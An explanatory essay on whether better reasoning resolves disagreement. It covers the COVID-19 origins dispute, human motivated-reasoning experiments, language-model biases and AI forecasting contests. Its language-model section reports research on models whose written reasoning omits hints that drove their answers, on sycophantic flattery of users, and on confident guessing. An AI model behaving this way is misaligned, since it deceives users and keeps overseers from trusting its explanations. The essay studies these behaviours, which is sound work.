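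Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) reports a more moderate estimate from a larger group of more than fifty superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. They discussed the question online from December 2023 and together gave a 74% probability to natural spillover and 25% to a research-related accident. Their record comes from questions with known outcomes, but the origin of the pandemic is still unresolved. They named the Rootclaim debate among the ten sources they found most interesting, so their estimate and the judges' verdict are not fully independent evidence.

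Alexander then bet that new evidence over the next two years would not lead superforecasters to favour a leak. In August 2026 he reported in *Open Thread 446* that superforecasters in a new poll had favoured a natural origin at about the same rate as before, and that he had won $250,000. He said he had been betting at least as much on human nature as on the virus, because he thought that decisive evidence rarely appears four to six years after an event and that people rarely change their minds without it.

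### The intelligence agencies and the WHO

US intelligence agencies are also divided over the origin of COVID-19. The National Intelligence Council, which brings together their analysis, set out their positions in a memo of 17 January 2025. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know obtained the memo through a lawsuit and described it in *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. The CIA had joined the FBI and the Department of Energy in favouring a research-related incident, while four other agencies and the Council still favoured natural contact with an animal. All regarded both explanations as plausible. Hart, who argues for a leak in the newsletter article *The Lab-Leak Memos*, reports that the CIA and the Department of Energy have low confidence in their judgements and the FBI has moderate confidence.

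Fortune (2025) reported that the CIA changed its position without new intelligence. The agency had reread old reports, looked at public sources and consulted experts, then drawn a different conclusion from much the same material. By contrast, the Council wrote that two agencies, whose names remain secret, had changed their confidence because of new reporting.

Counting the agencies on each side is a poor way to weigh their views, because some of them depend on the same sources. The Department of Energy, for example, relies on other agencies to collect information about the virus's origin. But a 2023 intelligence summary reproduced by Townhall records that the department and the FBI favoured a leak "for different reasons", so their agreement is more informative than if one had copied the other. Hart also counts the White House and a committee of the House of Representatives, but Al Jazeera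 notes that the White House's page, *Lab Leak* (2025), mainly restates the committee's findings and contains no new study.

In June 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) went further than the agencies had. Its *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID* treated a leak as established and accused Anthony Fauci, a former senior health official, of manipulating the agencies' assessments. Fauci had told Congress in 2024 that accusations of a cover-up were "preposterous". Çebi Demir (2026), in *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress*, reported that the agencies had still reached no definitive conclusion.

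The World Health Organization has not settled on an origin for COVID-19 either. When its panel of 27 experts reported in June 2025, WHO said that all hypotheses had to remain open (WHO, 2025). In a later *Nature* article, excerpted in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID’s origins*, 23 of the panel's original members wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, but that no one can be certain without more data.

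These groups don't all have the same evidence, so the dispute meets neither Blackwell and Dubins's condition of shared data nor Aumann's condition of a common prior. CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* quotes the WHO's director-general as saying that China had not provided hundreds of early viral sequences, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan, or information about work and safety at its laboratories. Neither the WHO nor its panel had seen other governments' intelligence reports. In its letter releasing the US memos, ODNI (2026) listed seven other agencies that had withheld parts of them. *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026) reports that in November a retired CIA officer disputed ODNI's claim that it could release no more.

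### Whether better reasoning narrows the range

The optimist can point to several ways the debate helped. Alexander went from about even odds to 90% in favour of a natural origin. The argument also became more precise. Wilf himself says the main question is now whether the cluster at the market is very strong evidence or negligible. Researchers could study this by examining how often a virus already spreading through a city is first noticed in a large market. A superintelligence could do similar work on every clue and keep track of how hundreds of clues depend on one another, which people do badly. Its estimate might then be much better than any of the six.

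The sceptic can point to Wilf, whose mind the debate did not change. By the end of it, Rootclaim had released an updated analysis that gave a leak a higher probability than at the start. Wilf conceded that Miller knew far more about the subject, but thought Miller's skill in arguing details had distracted the judges from the larger picture. If Wilf is right about the market, he had good reason to keep his view, but the same calculation would look equally convincing to him if he were wrong.

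Skilled reasoners can also expand a theory to fit awkward facts. Deigin suggested that scientists studying how pandemics begin might have deliberately given a virus natural-looking features, which would explain why some features don't look engineered. Miller had to explain why there were two early strains of the virus, and why the one closer to bat viruses turned up later and in patients who had not been to the market. He proposed that two infected animals had passed the virus to people a few days apart. Either explanation may be true. Under Bayes' rule, the reasoner must multiply by the probability of each added assumption, but the reasoner also chooses that probability. A more capable mind would think of more such explanations, and would need to be correspondingly better at judging how probable they are.

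The debate seems to have narrowed the range of views among people who arrived undecided, but it had little effect on those who had already built a model of the question. The unchanged superforecaster poll doesn't show whether the optimist or the sceptic is correct, because forecasters who saw no strong new evidence were right to keep their estimates.

Alexander suggests that Wilf train five other people in Rootclaim's method and see whether they independently reach the same answers to hard questions. That would test whether the method is consistent, though all five might learn the same mistakes. Testing whether the answers are correct would also require questions whose answers later became known.

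New evidence could still do more to resolve the disagreement than any improvement in method. The National Intelligence Council wrote in a 2023 memo, quoted by Hart, that proof a Chinese laboratory had held the virus or a close relative would significantly support a leak. A stored sample from an infected market animal, taken before the first human cases, would do the same for a natural origin. Wilf and Miller would probably agree on which origin either discovery supported, if they both trusted the record.

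## Whether ability protects against biased reasoning

Nobody can say for certain whether Wilf or Miller reasoned badly about COVID-19, because the answer is still unknown. Bias is easier to detect when a problem has a known answer that some people won't like. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when someone judges evidence by whether they like its conclusion. One might expect intelligent people to do this less than others, and a superintelligence to do it hardly at all.

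### The skin cream and the gun ban

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested that expectation on 1,111 American adults. Each participant read about an invented study and saw its results in a table. One version concerned a new cream for skin rashes:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

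About 75% of the people who used the cream got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't, so the cream seems to have done harm. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that two common shortcuts would give the wrong answer. One is to look only at the cream users, about three times as many of whom got better as got worse. The other is to compare how many people got better with and without the cream. About twice as many got better with it, but far more people used the cream than didn't.

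Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with cities in place of patients and crime in place of rashes. For each topic, some participants saw the column headings swapped, so that the right answer was that the cream or the ban had worked.

The researchers also gave everyone word problems to measure numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. If people disagree about scientific evidence because they don't understand it, the most numerate should disagree least. Kahan and colleagues favoured a different explanation. One voter's opinion about guns has no effect on crime, but a voter with the wrong opinion can lose friends and standing. People may therefore benefit from using their skill to defend their group's view, even though everyone is worse off when they all do it.

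The most numerate participants did much better than the rest on the skin cream question. On the gun ban question, liberals and conservatives split, most widely among the most numerate. Highly numerate partisans were about 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't, compared with about 25 points for less numerate partisans.

Skill can widen this gap without making anyone's reasoning worse. Suppose everyone first glances at the table and gets the wrong answer. People who like that answer stop there. People who dislike it do the full calculation, which succeeds 30% of the time for the less numerate and 80% for the highly numerate. The gap in accuracy between those who like the first answer and those who dislike it would then be 30 points in the less numerate group and 80 in the highly numerate group. A mind that did the full calculation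 every time would have no gap, so if people are biased only because they stop too early, fast and tireless calculation would remove the bias.

### Repeating the experiment

The 20-point difference between the two groups had a margin of error of about 16 points, so the experiment needed repeating. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment about immigration with 746 people in Western Europe. Participants' politics again affected how they read the numbers, but the most numerate were no more polarised than the rest.

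Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, repeated the original study on a large scale, having publicly committed to an analysis plan so that they could not choose a more flattering one later. They did not find good evidence for the theory. People did favour answers that suited their politics, but in some of the data numeracy made no difference to this bias, and in the rest the bias appeared only among the most numerate. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) also failed to find support for the theory in *No Association Between Numerical Ability and Politically Motivated Reasoning in a Large US Probability Sample*.

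So the evidence that skill makes political bias worse is weak, but these studies don't show that skill removes the bias either, which the optimist's argument requires.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, question whether the bias has much to do with loyalty. Liberals and conservatives already hold different factual beliefs about gun control, and anyone who gets a surprising result has reason to suspect a mistake. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a study will show crime falling, and her mental arithmetic is right 80% of the time. She calculates that crime rose. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the table really shows a rise are 1:9 × 4 = 4:9, or 31%, so she should conclude that she has probably miscalculated. A reader who had been 90% sure of a rise, and got the same answer, should now be 97% sure.

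In three studies, Tappin and his colleagues separated the effects of existing beliefs and party loyalty on people's reasoning. Loyalty had an effect of its own, but they found no evidence that this effect was stronger in more sophisticated thinkers. The effect of existing beliefs, however, was fairly consistently stronger in those thinkers.

Bayes' rule alone doesn't easily explain that last result. If the reader's arithmetic were right 99% of the time, her odds of a rise would be 11:1, so greater skill should make her expectations matter less. Selective checking explains the result better, because skilled people gain more from the checks they make. Selective checking also doesn't require loyalty to a group. A superintelligence with no party or friends to please would still have expectations and would still have to decide which results to check.

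Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) looked at a wider range of one-sided reasoning in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*. In one of the experiments they describe, American students read that a German car was unusually likely to kill people in other vehicles, and about 78% thought the United States should ban it. Other students read the same statistics about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and about 51% thought Germany should ban it. More intelligent students showed about as much bias as the others. Across many tasks of this kind, Stanovich and his colleagues found very little relation between intelligence and one-sided reasoning.

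Intelligence helps with some other reasoning errors. More intelligent people are better at reading tables like Kahan's when the subject is neutral, and at accepting a valid argument whose conclusion sounds false. But they usually do so after an experimenter has made clear that the task calls for careful logic, a cue they don't get in everyday argument. All of these studies compare people with other people, so they can't establish what happens at levels of ability far beyond the human range.

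### Whether language models reason towards a wanted conclusion

A large language model is an AI system that developers train to predict text and then train further to act as an assistant or agent. It doesn't risk losing friends over its conclusions, but it may pick up biased reasoning from the writing of people who do.

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four political experiments with ten models in place of the original 8,558 participants. In one, people gave their opinion of a 2007 US energy law. Some first learned where each party stood and were told they would have to justify their party loyalty, which moved them towards their party's position. Others were told they would have to justify their opinion, a cue meant to encourage accuracy. Pate and colleagues gave the models the same texts, then compared the average human and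 model answers across all versions of each experiment.

They measured the match with a correlation that is 1 when people and a model rank all the versions in the same order and around 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The highest correlation was 0.53, for one model in one experiment, and most models averaged below 0.3, so the cues that sway people did not sway the models in the same way.

This is weaker evidence of impartiality than it may seem. Only three of the ten models gave enough usable answers in all four experiments, and the wording of the information affected how often several models declined to answer. Most of the models were small or inexpensive. They were also less consistent than people. In the two experiments that asked for ratings of the arguments, people's opinions correlated with their own ratings at 0.79 and 0.90, while the highest correlations for any model were 0.77 and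 0.66.

Models can show a more human pattern when given an identity. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2025) told eight models to answer as particular kinds of people and gave them a version of Kahan's task. Models assigned a political character were up to 90% more likely to read the gun-control numbers correctly when the right answer fit that character's politics. Asking the models to avoid bias helped little. But Pate and colleagues gave some of their models demographic profiles in one experiment, and the answers still did not follow the human pattern, so the effect seems to depend on the task or the character.

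In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) suggest how a chain of reasoning can go wrong in this way. They treat a person's mind as something like a language model, which acts by continuing familiar patterns. In their theory, the same network produces both fast intuition and slow deliberation, which many psychologists attribute to separate systems, and deliberation is a longer chain of steps. This can correct a first impression, but a strong habit or identity can also steer every step.

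They illustrate this with an imaginary supporter of gun control who looks at Kahan's table. He notices that crime fell in many of the cities with a ban, as he expected. To be careful, he works out the rates and finds that crime fell more often in cities without a ban. He suspects an error, then reasons that the two groups of cities probably differed from the start, so comparing rates isn't valid. He goes back to the raw totals and concludes that the ban worked.

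His objection to the rates is reasonable, and a statistician might raise it. But it applies just as much to the raw totals, and he thought of it only after seeing a result he didn't like. Doing the full calculation did not help him, so tireless calculation does not cure this kind of bias. A more numerate person would know more objections like this, and a superintelligence would know even more.

The supporter is invented, but experiments have found models justifying answers they reached for other reasons. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no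 mention of the hint that prompted it.

### Biases that training creates

A model can be biased even if it has no preference about what is true, because training reinforces whatever scores well, and true answers don't always score best.

One result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. The company explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and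 thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested three leading models by asking them questions about mathematics and medicine and then disputing their answers. The models changed their answers to agree with the user in 58% of cases, going from wrong to right in about 44% of all cases and from right to wrong in about 15%. Agreeing with users is useful when they are correct, which is partly why it is hard to train away. It is most dangerous on contested questions, where users on both sides may be equally confident.

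A user can also influence a model without arguing, by asking a leading question. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, give the example of MSG, a flavouring that is safe in small doses. Asking which health risks of MSG scientists have proven invites a list of harms, while asking which studies confirm that it is safe invites a correct answer. Kim and Torr found that such changes in wording substantially affected several models' accuracy on factual questions.

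Training also rewards guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 25% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting doubt. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers who train and select models for high scores on such tests will therefore favour confident guessers.

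Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs three points:

expected score = p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3

The expected score is zero when p, the chance that the answer is right, is 75%. Guessing gains points on average only above that threshold, and a guess with a 25% chance of being right loses an average of two points.

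OpenAI reported that its o4-mini model answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, and declined to answer 1%. Its later GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. The older model scores higher if only correct answers count, although it was wrong nearly three times as often.

Developers can also give a model a political slant, by accident or on purpose. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked about 10,000 Americans to judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, users saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. These ratings measure perception, and an answer can seem slanted without containing a false statement.

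Deliberate changes are easier to trace. The New York Times (2025), in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, put 41 political questions to successive versions of xAI's chatbot Grok. By July 2025, changes to Grok's written instructions had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (2025) reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. That finding concerns statements of fact as well as tone, though others should repeat the test because the Center belongs to a rival government. Greater ability offers no obvious protection against such changes, because developers decide which answers count as good and can train a very capable model to give them as easily as a weak one.

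### What scale does to calibration

Even a model that isn't biased toward any conclusion can be overconfident. Researchers often measure this with expected calibration error. They group a model's answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. A model whose stated confidence is always 90% but whose accuracy is 60% has an error of 0.30.

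Larger models' stated confidence often matches their accuracy more closely, but they don't necessarily become better at doubting themselves. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On school science questions, accuracy in one family of models rose from 34% for the smallest to 92% for the largest, and calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.50 to 0.02. But on both of Shen's tests, every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100%. The larger models were better calibrated mainly because their accuracy rose to match their stated confidence, which hardly changed.

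If so, overconfidence should return when the questions get harder. It did on Shen's other test, TruthfulQA, which uses questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. The largest model was right 79% of the time on that test, and its calibration error rose to 0.13.

In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) tried to separate size from accuracy. They looked at 1,436 questions that three models of 8, 12 and 14 billion parameters either all got right or all got wrong, so each model's accuracy was 54%. The Brier score got worse as the models got larger. But the three models came from different developers, so something other than size may explain the difference. The researchers also measured confidence with a probe, a small program trained to estimate from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right, rather than by asking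 the models how confident they were.

The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant can also harm calibration. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported a calibration error of 0.007 before this training and 0.074 after it, on a subset of a standard multiple-choice exam.

Results for the strongest models of 2025 are mixed. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) wrote *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, and asked models to state their confidence. GPT-4o answered about 3% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 89%. The exam's website later listed GPT-5 with 25% accuracy and an error of 50%. The exam calculates this error with a slightly different formula, which gives large gaps more weight. The error fell by 39 points while accuracy rose by only 22, so GPT-5's stated confidence was probably also lower than GPT-4o's, but it was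 still far too high.

AI models that knew more were not always more willing to decline questions they couldn't answer. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 questions that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy at the time, 53%, but when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of declining. Only three of the models in the original test scored above zero.

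### Measuring and removing a model's biases

The optimist can reply that these are all faults in particular training methods, and are much easier to study in models than in people. A developer can ask a model the same question thousands of times, changing only the political labels, and then train it until the labels make no difference. A psychologist cannot run the same test on a person, who would remember the earlier question.

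There is evidence that this works. In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI reported that on prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. The company was testing its own product, but a fall of that size in a few months would be remarkable in people. Westwood and his colleagues found that users perceived less slant when models were told to be neutral. Kim and Torr compared a model's internal activity on pairs of questions with opposite slants, used the difference to push the model in either direction, and combined the answers it gave at several strengths. They report that this consistently reduced the effect of leading questions, without retraining.

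Developers can also reduce overconfidence. If only 60% of the answers a model gives with 95% confidence are right, a developer can relabel 95% as 60%. Shen used 200 questions with known answers to set the new labels, and reduced one small model's calibration error on school science from 0.69 to 0.03.

But that model was right only about a quarter of the time, and its stated confidence was almost unrelated to which answers were right. After relabelling, it behaved much like the forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. Shen proves that relabelling can never separate right answers from wrong ones any better if it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. Even a more accurate model can fail to separate them. Gemma 3 12B answered 89% of the science questions correctly, but in a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence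 only about 51% of the time.

A better method would draw on knowledge that the model has but does not express. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) adapts the likelihood ratio to do this. It compares the probability a model assigns to a sentence after text that introduces it as true with the probability after text that introduces it as false. A higher probability after the first introduction is evidence that the sentence is true. Across more than 48,000 statements in eight languages, the method's average calibration error was 0.115, compared with 0.339 for asking the model directly whether each statement was true.

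The improvement in overall accuracy was much smaller. The method's average Brier score was 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Its calibration was best in Hindi and Thai, the two languages in which it was worst at telling true statements from false ones.

A developer who does not know the right answer to a contested question can still train a model to give the same answer whoever asks. This removes sycophancy, but the answer may be wrong. To train the model to be right, or to be confident only when it is right, the developer needs questions with known answers, and must hope that what the model learns from them carries over to contested ones.

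Hager and colleagues found that ability may not protect against biased reasoning. They trained probes on questions that models nearly always got right. For the smallest of their three models, a probe that estimated the chance of success before the model answered had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.07 on another set of easy questions and 0.72 on graduate-level science. When they disrupted the model during the probe's training, so that the probe was trained on more failures, the science score improved to 0.27. Similar changes helped in most of their other tests. But the model answered only about 25% of the science questions correctly, so a probe that ignored the model's internal activity and always predicted 25% would have scored 0.19.

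## What forecasting contests show about machine judgement

When a test of a model's judgement uses questions with known answers, the model may have read those answers in its training text. Forecasting questions avoid this problem because nobody knows the answer when forecasters make their predictions, and anyone can check it weeks or months later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says such tests therefore carry no risk of contamination from training.

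Forecasts have to be made before the events they predict. Developers can also test a system on past events and try to hide later information, but a web search may return an article from after the event, and hiding information doesn't remove an election result the model has already learned.

### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a contest of this kind, which the Forecasting Research Institute still runs. Every two weeks the competing systems receive 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of political violence. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots over a certain thirty days than its average for the past year. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One was whether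 fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 casualties among uniformed personnel by the end of September 2025.

Ordinary Brier scores can't fairly compare forecasters who answered different questions, because some questions are easier than others. The Institute therefore adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's own squared error:

adjusted score = (forecast − outcome)² − (market price − outcome)²

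Suppose the market gives a ceasefire a 60% chance and a forecaster gives it 80%. If the ceasefire happens, the forecaster scores 0.04 − 0.16 = −0.12, and if it doesn't, the forecaster scores 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always repeats the market price scores zero. Dataset questions have no market price, so the Institute estimates their difficulty from how well the forecasters did on them as a group. It then converts the scores back to the ordinary Brier scale.

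### From a clear lead to a near tie

In the first round, in 2024, the median forecast from members of the public beat every model. By October 2025 the public's forecast had fallen to 22nd place. *How well can large language models predict the future*, published that month by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had the best score of any model, 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). GPT-4, released two years earlier, had scored 0.131. If models kept improving at the same rate, they would match the superforecasters in November 2026, though the margin of error ran from December 2025 to January 2028.

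These models mostly worked from a simple prompt, without access to the news. The Institute then invited outside teams to enter systems with any tools they liked. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, describe how the two best entries worked in January 2026. xAI gave an early version of its Grok 4.20 model the question and some search tools, then averaged its eight forecasts.

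The other team, Cassi, built a longer process. Its system first breaks the question into smaller ones. For a question about whether a government will fall by June, these might include when parliament next votes and which coalition partners have threatened to leave. The system searches for recent material on each, discards whatever is out of date or irrelevant, and gets forecasts from several models. Another model reads their reasoning and produces a final probability. On market questions, if the forecast differs greatly from the market price, a model then reviews it and may change it.

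In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A statistical test no longer found a significant difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap this large about 41% of the time. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The Institute described the results as more consistent with a tie than with an AI lead.

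Another contest, the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, soon had an AI winner. The Cup is a seasonal tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, open to people and AI systems. Its questions that summer included the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak from a ship. While it was under way, Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that Metaculus forecasters gave an AI a 15% chance of winning. When the Cup ended on 5 September, AI systems had come first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The Hindustan Times reported that the winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His system beat those of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

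The Cup's human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world. Metaculus runs a stricter comparison between ten of its professional forecasters, known as Pros, and the ten AI systems, or bots, that did best on a separate set of questions. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question against the Pros, where zero would be a tie:

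| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The Pros have won every time, but their last two wins were too narrow to rule out luck. According to Metaculus, they did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions in the spring, though the bots tended to have larger margins on the questions they won. Nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot that season, but only four did in the summer. Metaculus (2026) had projected in February that AI models would pass the Pros by mid-2027.

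Combining the bots' forecasts helped only when the bots were good forecasters. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 in the summer, far worse than the team of ten.

### The age of the human scores

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim that models match superforecasters. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters on ForecastBench gave their answers in July 2024, largely alone and with little chance to revise them. Superforecasters normally discuss a question and update their forecasts as news arrives, and a large randomised trial found that teams outperform individuals. The company says models have not equalled superforecasters in its own client work, but it admits the sample is small.

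The Institute concedes that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters never answered the same question, so the comparison relies entirely on other models that shared questions with each of them. The Institute planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026, but it doesn't appear to have published any results by early December.

Another feature of the contest favours the humans. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post noted that it compared a single model with the median of a group of superforecasters, and the median of a group usually beats most of its members.

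Much of Good Judgment's objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus series, because people and bots forecast the same questions in the same season. The Pros' lead fell from 20 points in 2025 to almost nothing in 2026, so the narrowing isn't just a product of old human scores. But the Pros' score uses the median of their forecasts, and a team that argued and revised its views together might still have beaten the bots clearly.

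### Copying the market

Many ForecastBench entries include the market price in the prompt. Bastani and his colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly repeated that price. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and half were within half a percentage point of the price. A model can score well this way without showing any judgement of its own.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked how many entries improved on the market price. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did demonstrably better after allowing for the few that would beat it by luck among so many entries. The test was slightly harsh on entrants because it used the market price on the day forecasts were due, while they saw one from ten days earlier. But about three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no better than they would have by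 submitting the older price unchanged.

Dominus also looked at simple models that had answered the same questions with and without the market price. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* explains that on the Brier Index, always saying 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. On that scale, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while repeating the price would have earned about 71. The models couldn't search the news, so their scores are weak evidence about the best systems. Still, Cassi's team reported that its system gained nearly 0.01 Brier points from the step that compares its forecast with the market, when the whole gap to the superforecasters was 0.017.

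The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some used them. One wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. The superforecasters beat the market by 0.017 Brier points, and Cassi's system beat it by 0.022. The evidence of improvement on the price is strongest for these two entries, because other people had singled them out before Dominus ran the tests. On market questions, the superforecasters and the best AI system both started with a crowd's answer and probably improved it a little.

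Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test of an AI system on past interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. The system did about as well as the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters did better. In September 2025 they were certain that the Fed would cut rates, and it did. The market's probability had been in the low nineties, and the AI's had at times been below 90%.

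But some AI systems have apparently made money by betting against market prices, which a system that only copied those prices couldn't do. The Hindustan Times reports that a developer behind the startup Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Nobody has counted the developers who tried this and lost. Alexander also thinks speed explains much of the profit, since an AI can look for mistakes in hundreds of markets a week while a person needs hours for each one.

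### Luck in a single tournament

Luck matters a great deal in a contest with few questions. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening. One forecaster correctly says 80%, and another is overconfident and says 90%. The event happens four times in five, and each time the overconfident forecaster gets the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.04. The fifth time, the better forecaster scores 0.64 against 0.81, which more than makes up the difference. Over fifty such independent questions, roughly the number in a Metaculus Cup, the overconfident forecaster would still finish ahead about 19% of the time.

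The Cup's standings change a lot from one season to the next. Partway through the summer, only two of the leading human forecasters from the spring were still in the top ten, and a Preseen system that had done well in the spring was 40th. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote in his newsletter Telling the Future that AI's recent successes in tournaments were more like "exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests. Three AI systems in the top five are less likely to be luck than one would be, but they aren't three independent successes, because many entrants build on the same few models and are likely to be right or wrong together.

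De Neufville had written a year earlier that models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he has since changed his mind. He still thinks models generally have worse judgement than people. But he now believes judgement matters less than he thought, because forecasters often use it in place of research they have no time to do. An AI system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

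### Narayanan and Kapoor on irreducible error

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI forecasting to level off at about its current ability. In a passage Alexander quotes, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They think the best human forecasters have already removed nearly all the error that can be removed, and that most of what remains comes from randomness in the events themselves.

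The Brier score shows what this would mean. If an event's true chance is p and the forecast is f, then

expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

When the true chance is 80%, the unavoidable part of the score is 0.16, even for a perfect forecaster. A forecast of 70% adds 0.01 for the forecaster's error. The superforecasters' 0.081 on ForecastBench must also consist of these two parts, but nobody knows how large each one is. A perfect AI could improve on their score by only 0.006 if 0.075 of it is unavoidable, but could roughly halve it if 0.04 is.

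It is also hard to say which errors are unavoidable. A close vote in parliament may look like a coin toss to someone who has read only the headlines, but someone who has found out how the undecided members will vote can be nearly certain of the result. Some apparent randomness is therefore missing information that a more diligent forecaster could find. Barbara Mellers and her colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. Most people were evidently far from the limit of what can be predicted, but superforecasters may be much closer to it.

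No AI system has clearly beaten the best human teams so far. This is consistent with what Narayanan and Kapoor argue, but the results would look much the same if AI were about to overtake those teams. The bots' improvement between spring and summer 2026 was too small to distinguish from chance, so it doesn't show whether progress has stopped or continued. The contests also cover much more than geopolitics. Half of ForecastBench's questions are drawn from datasets, and quick access to records helps most on these.

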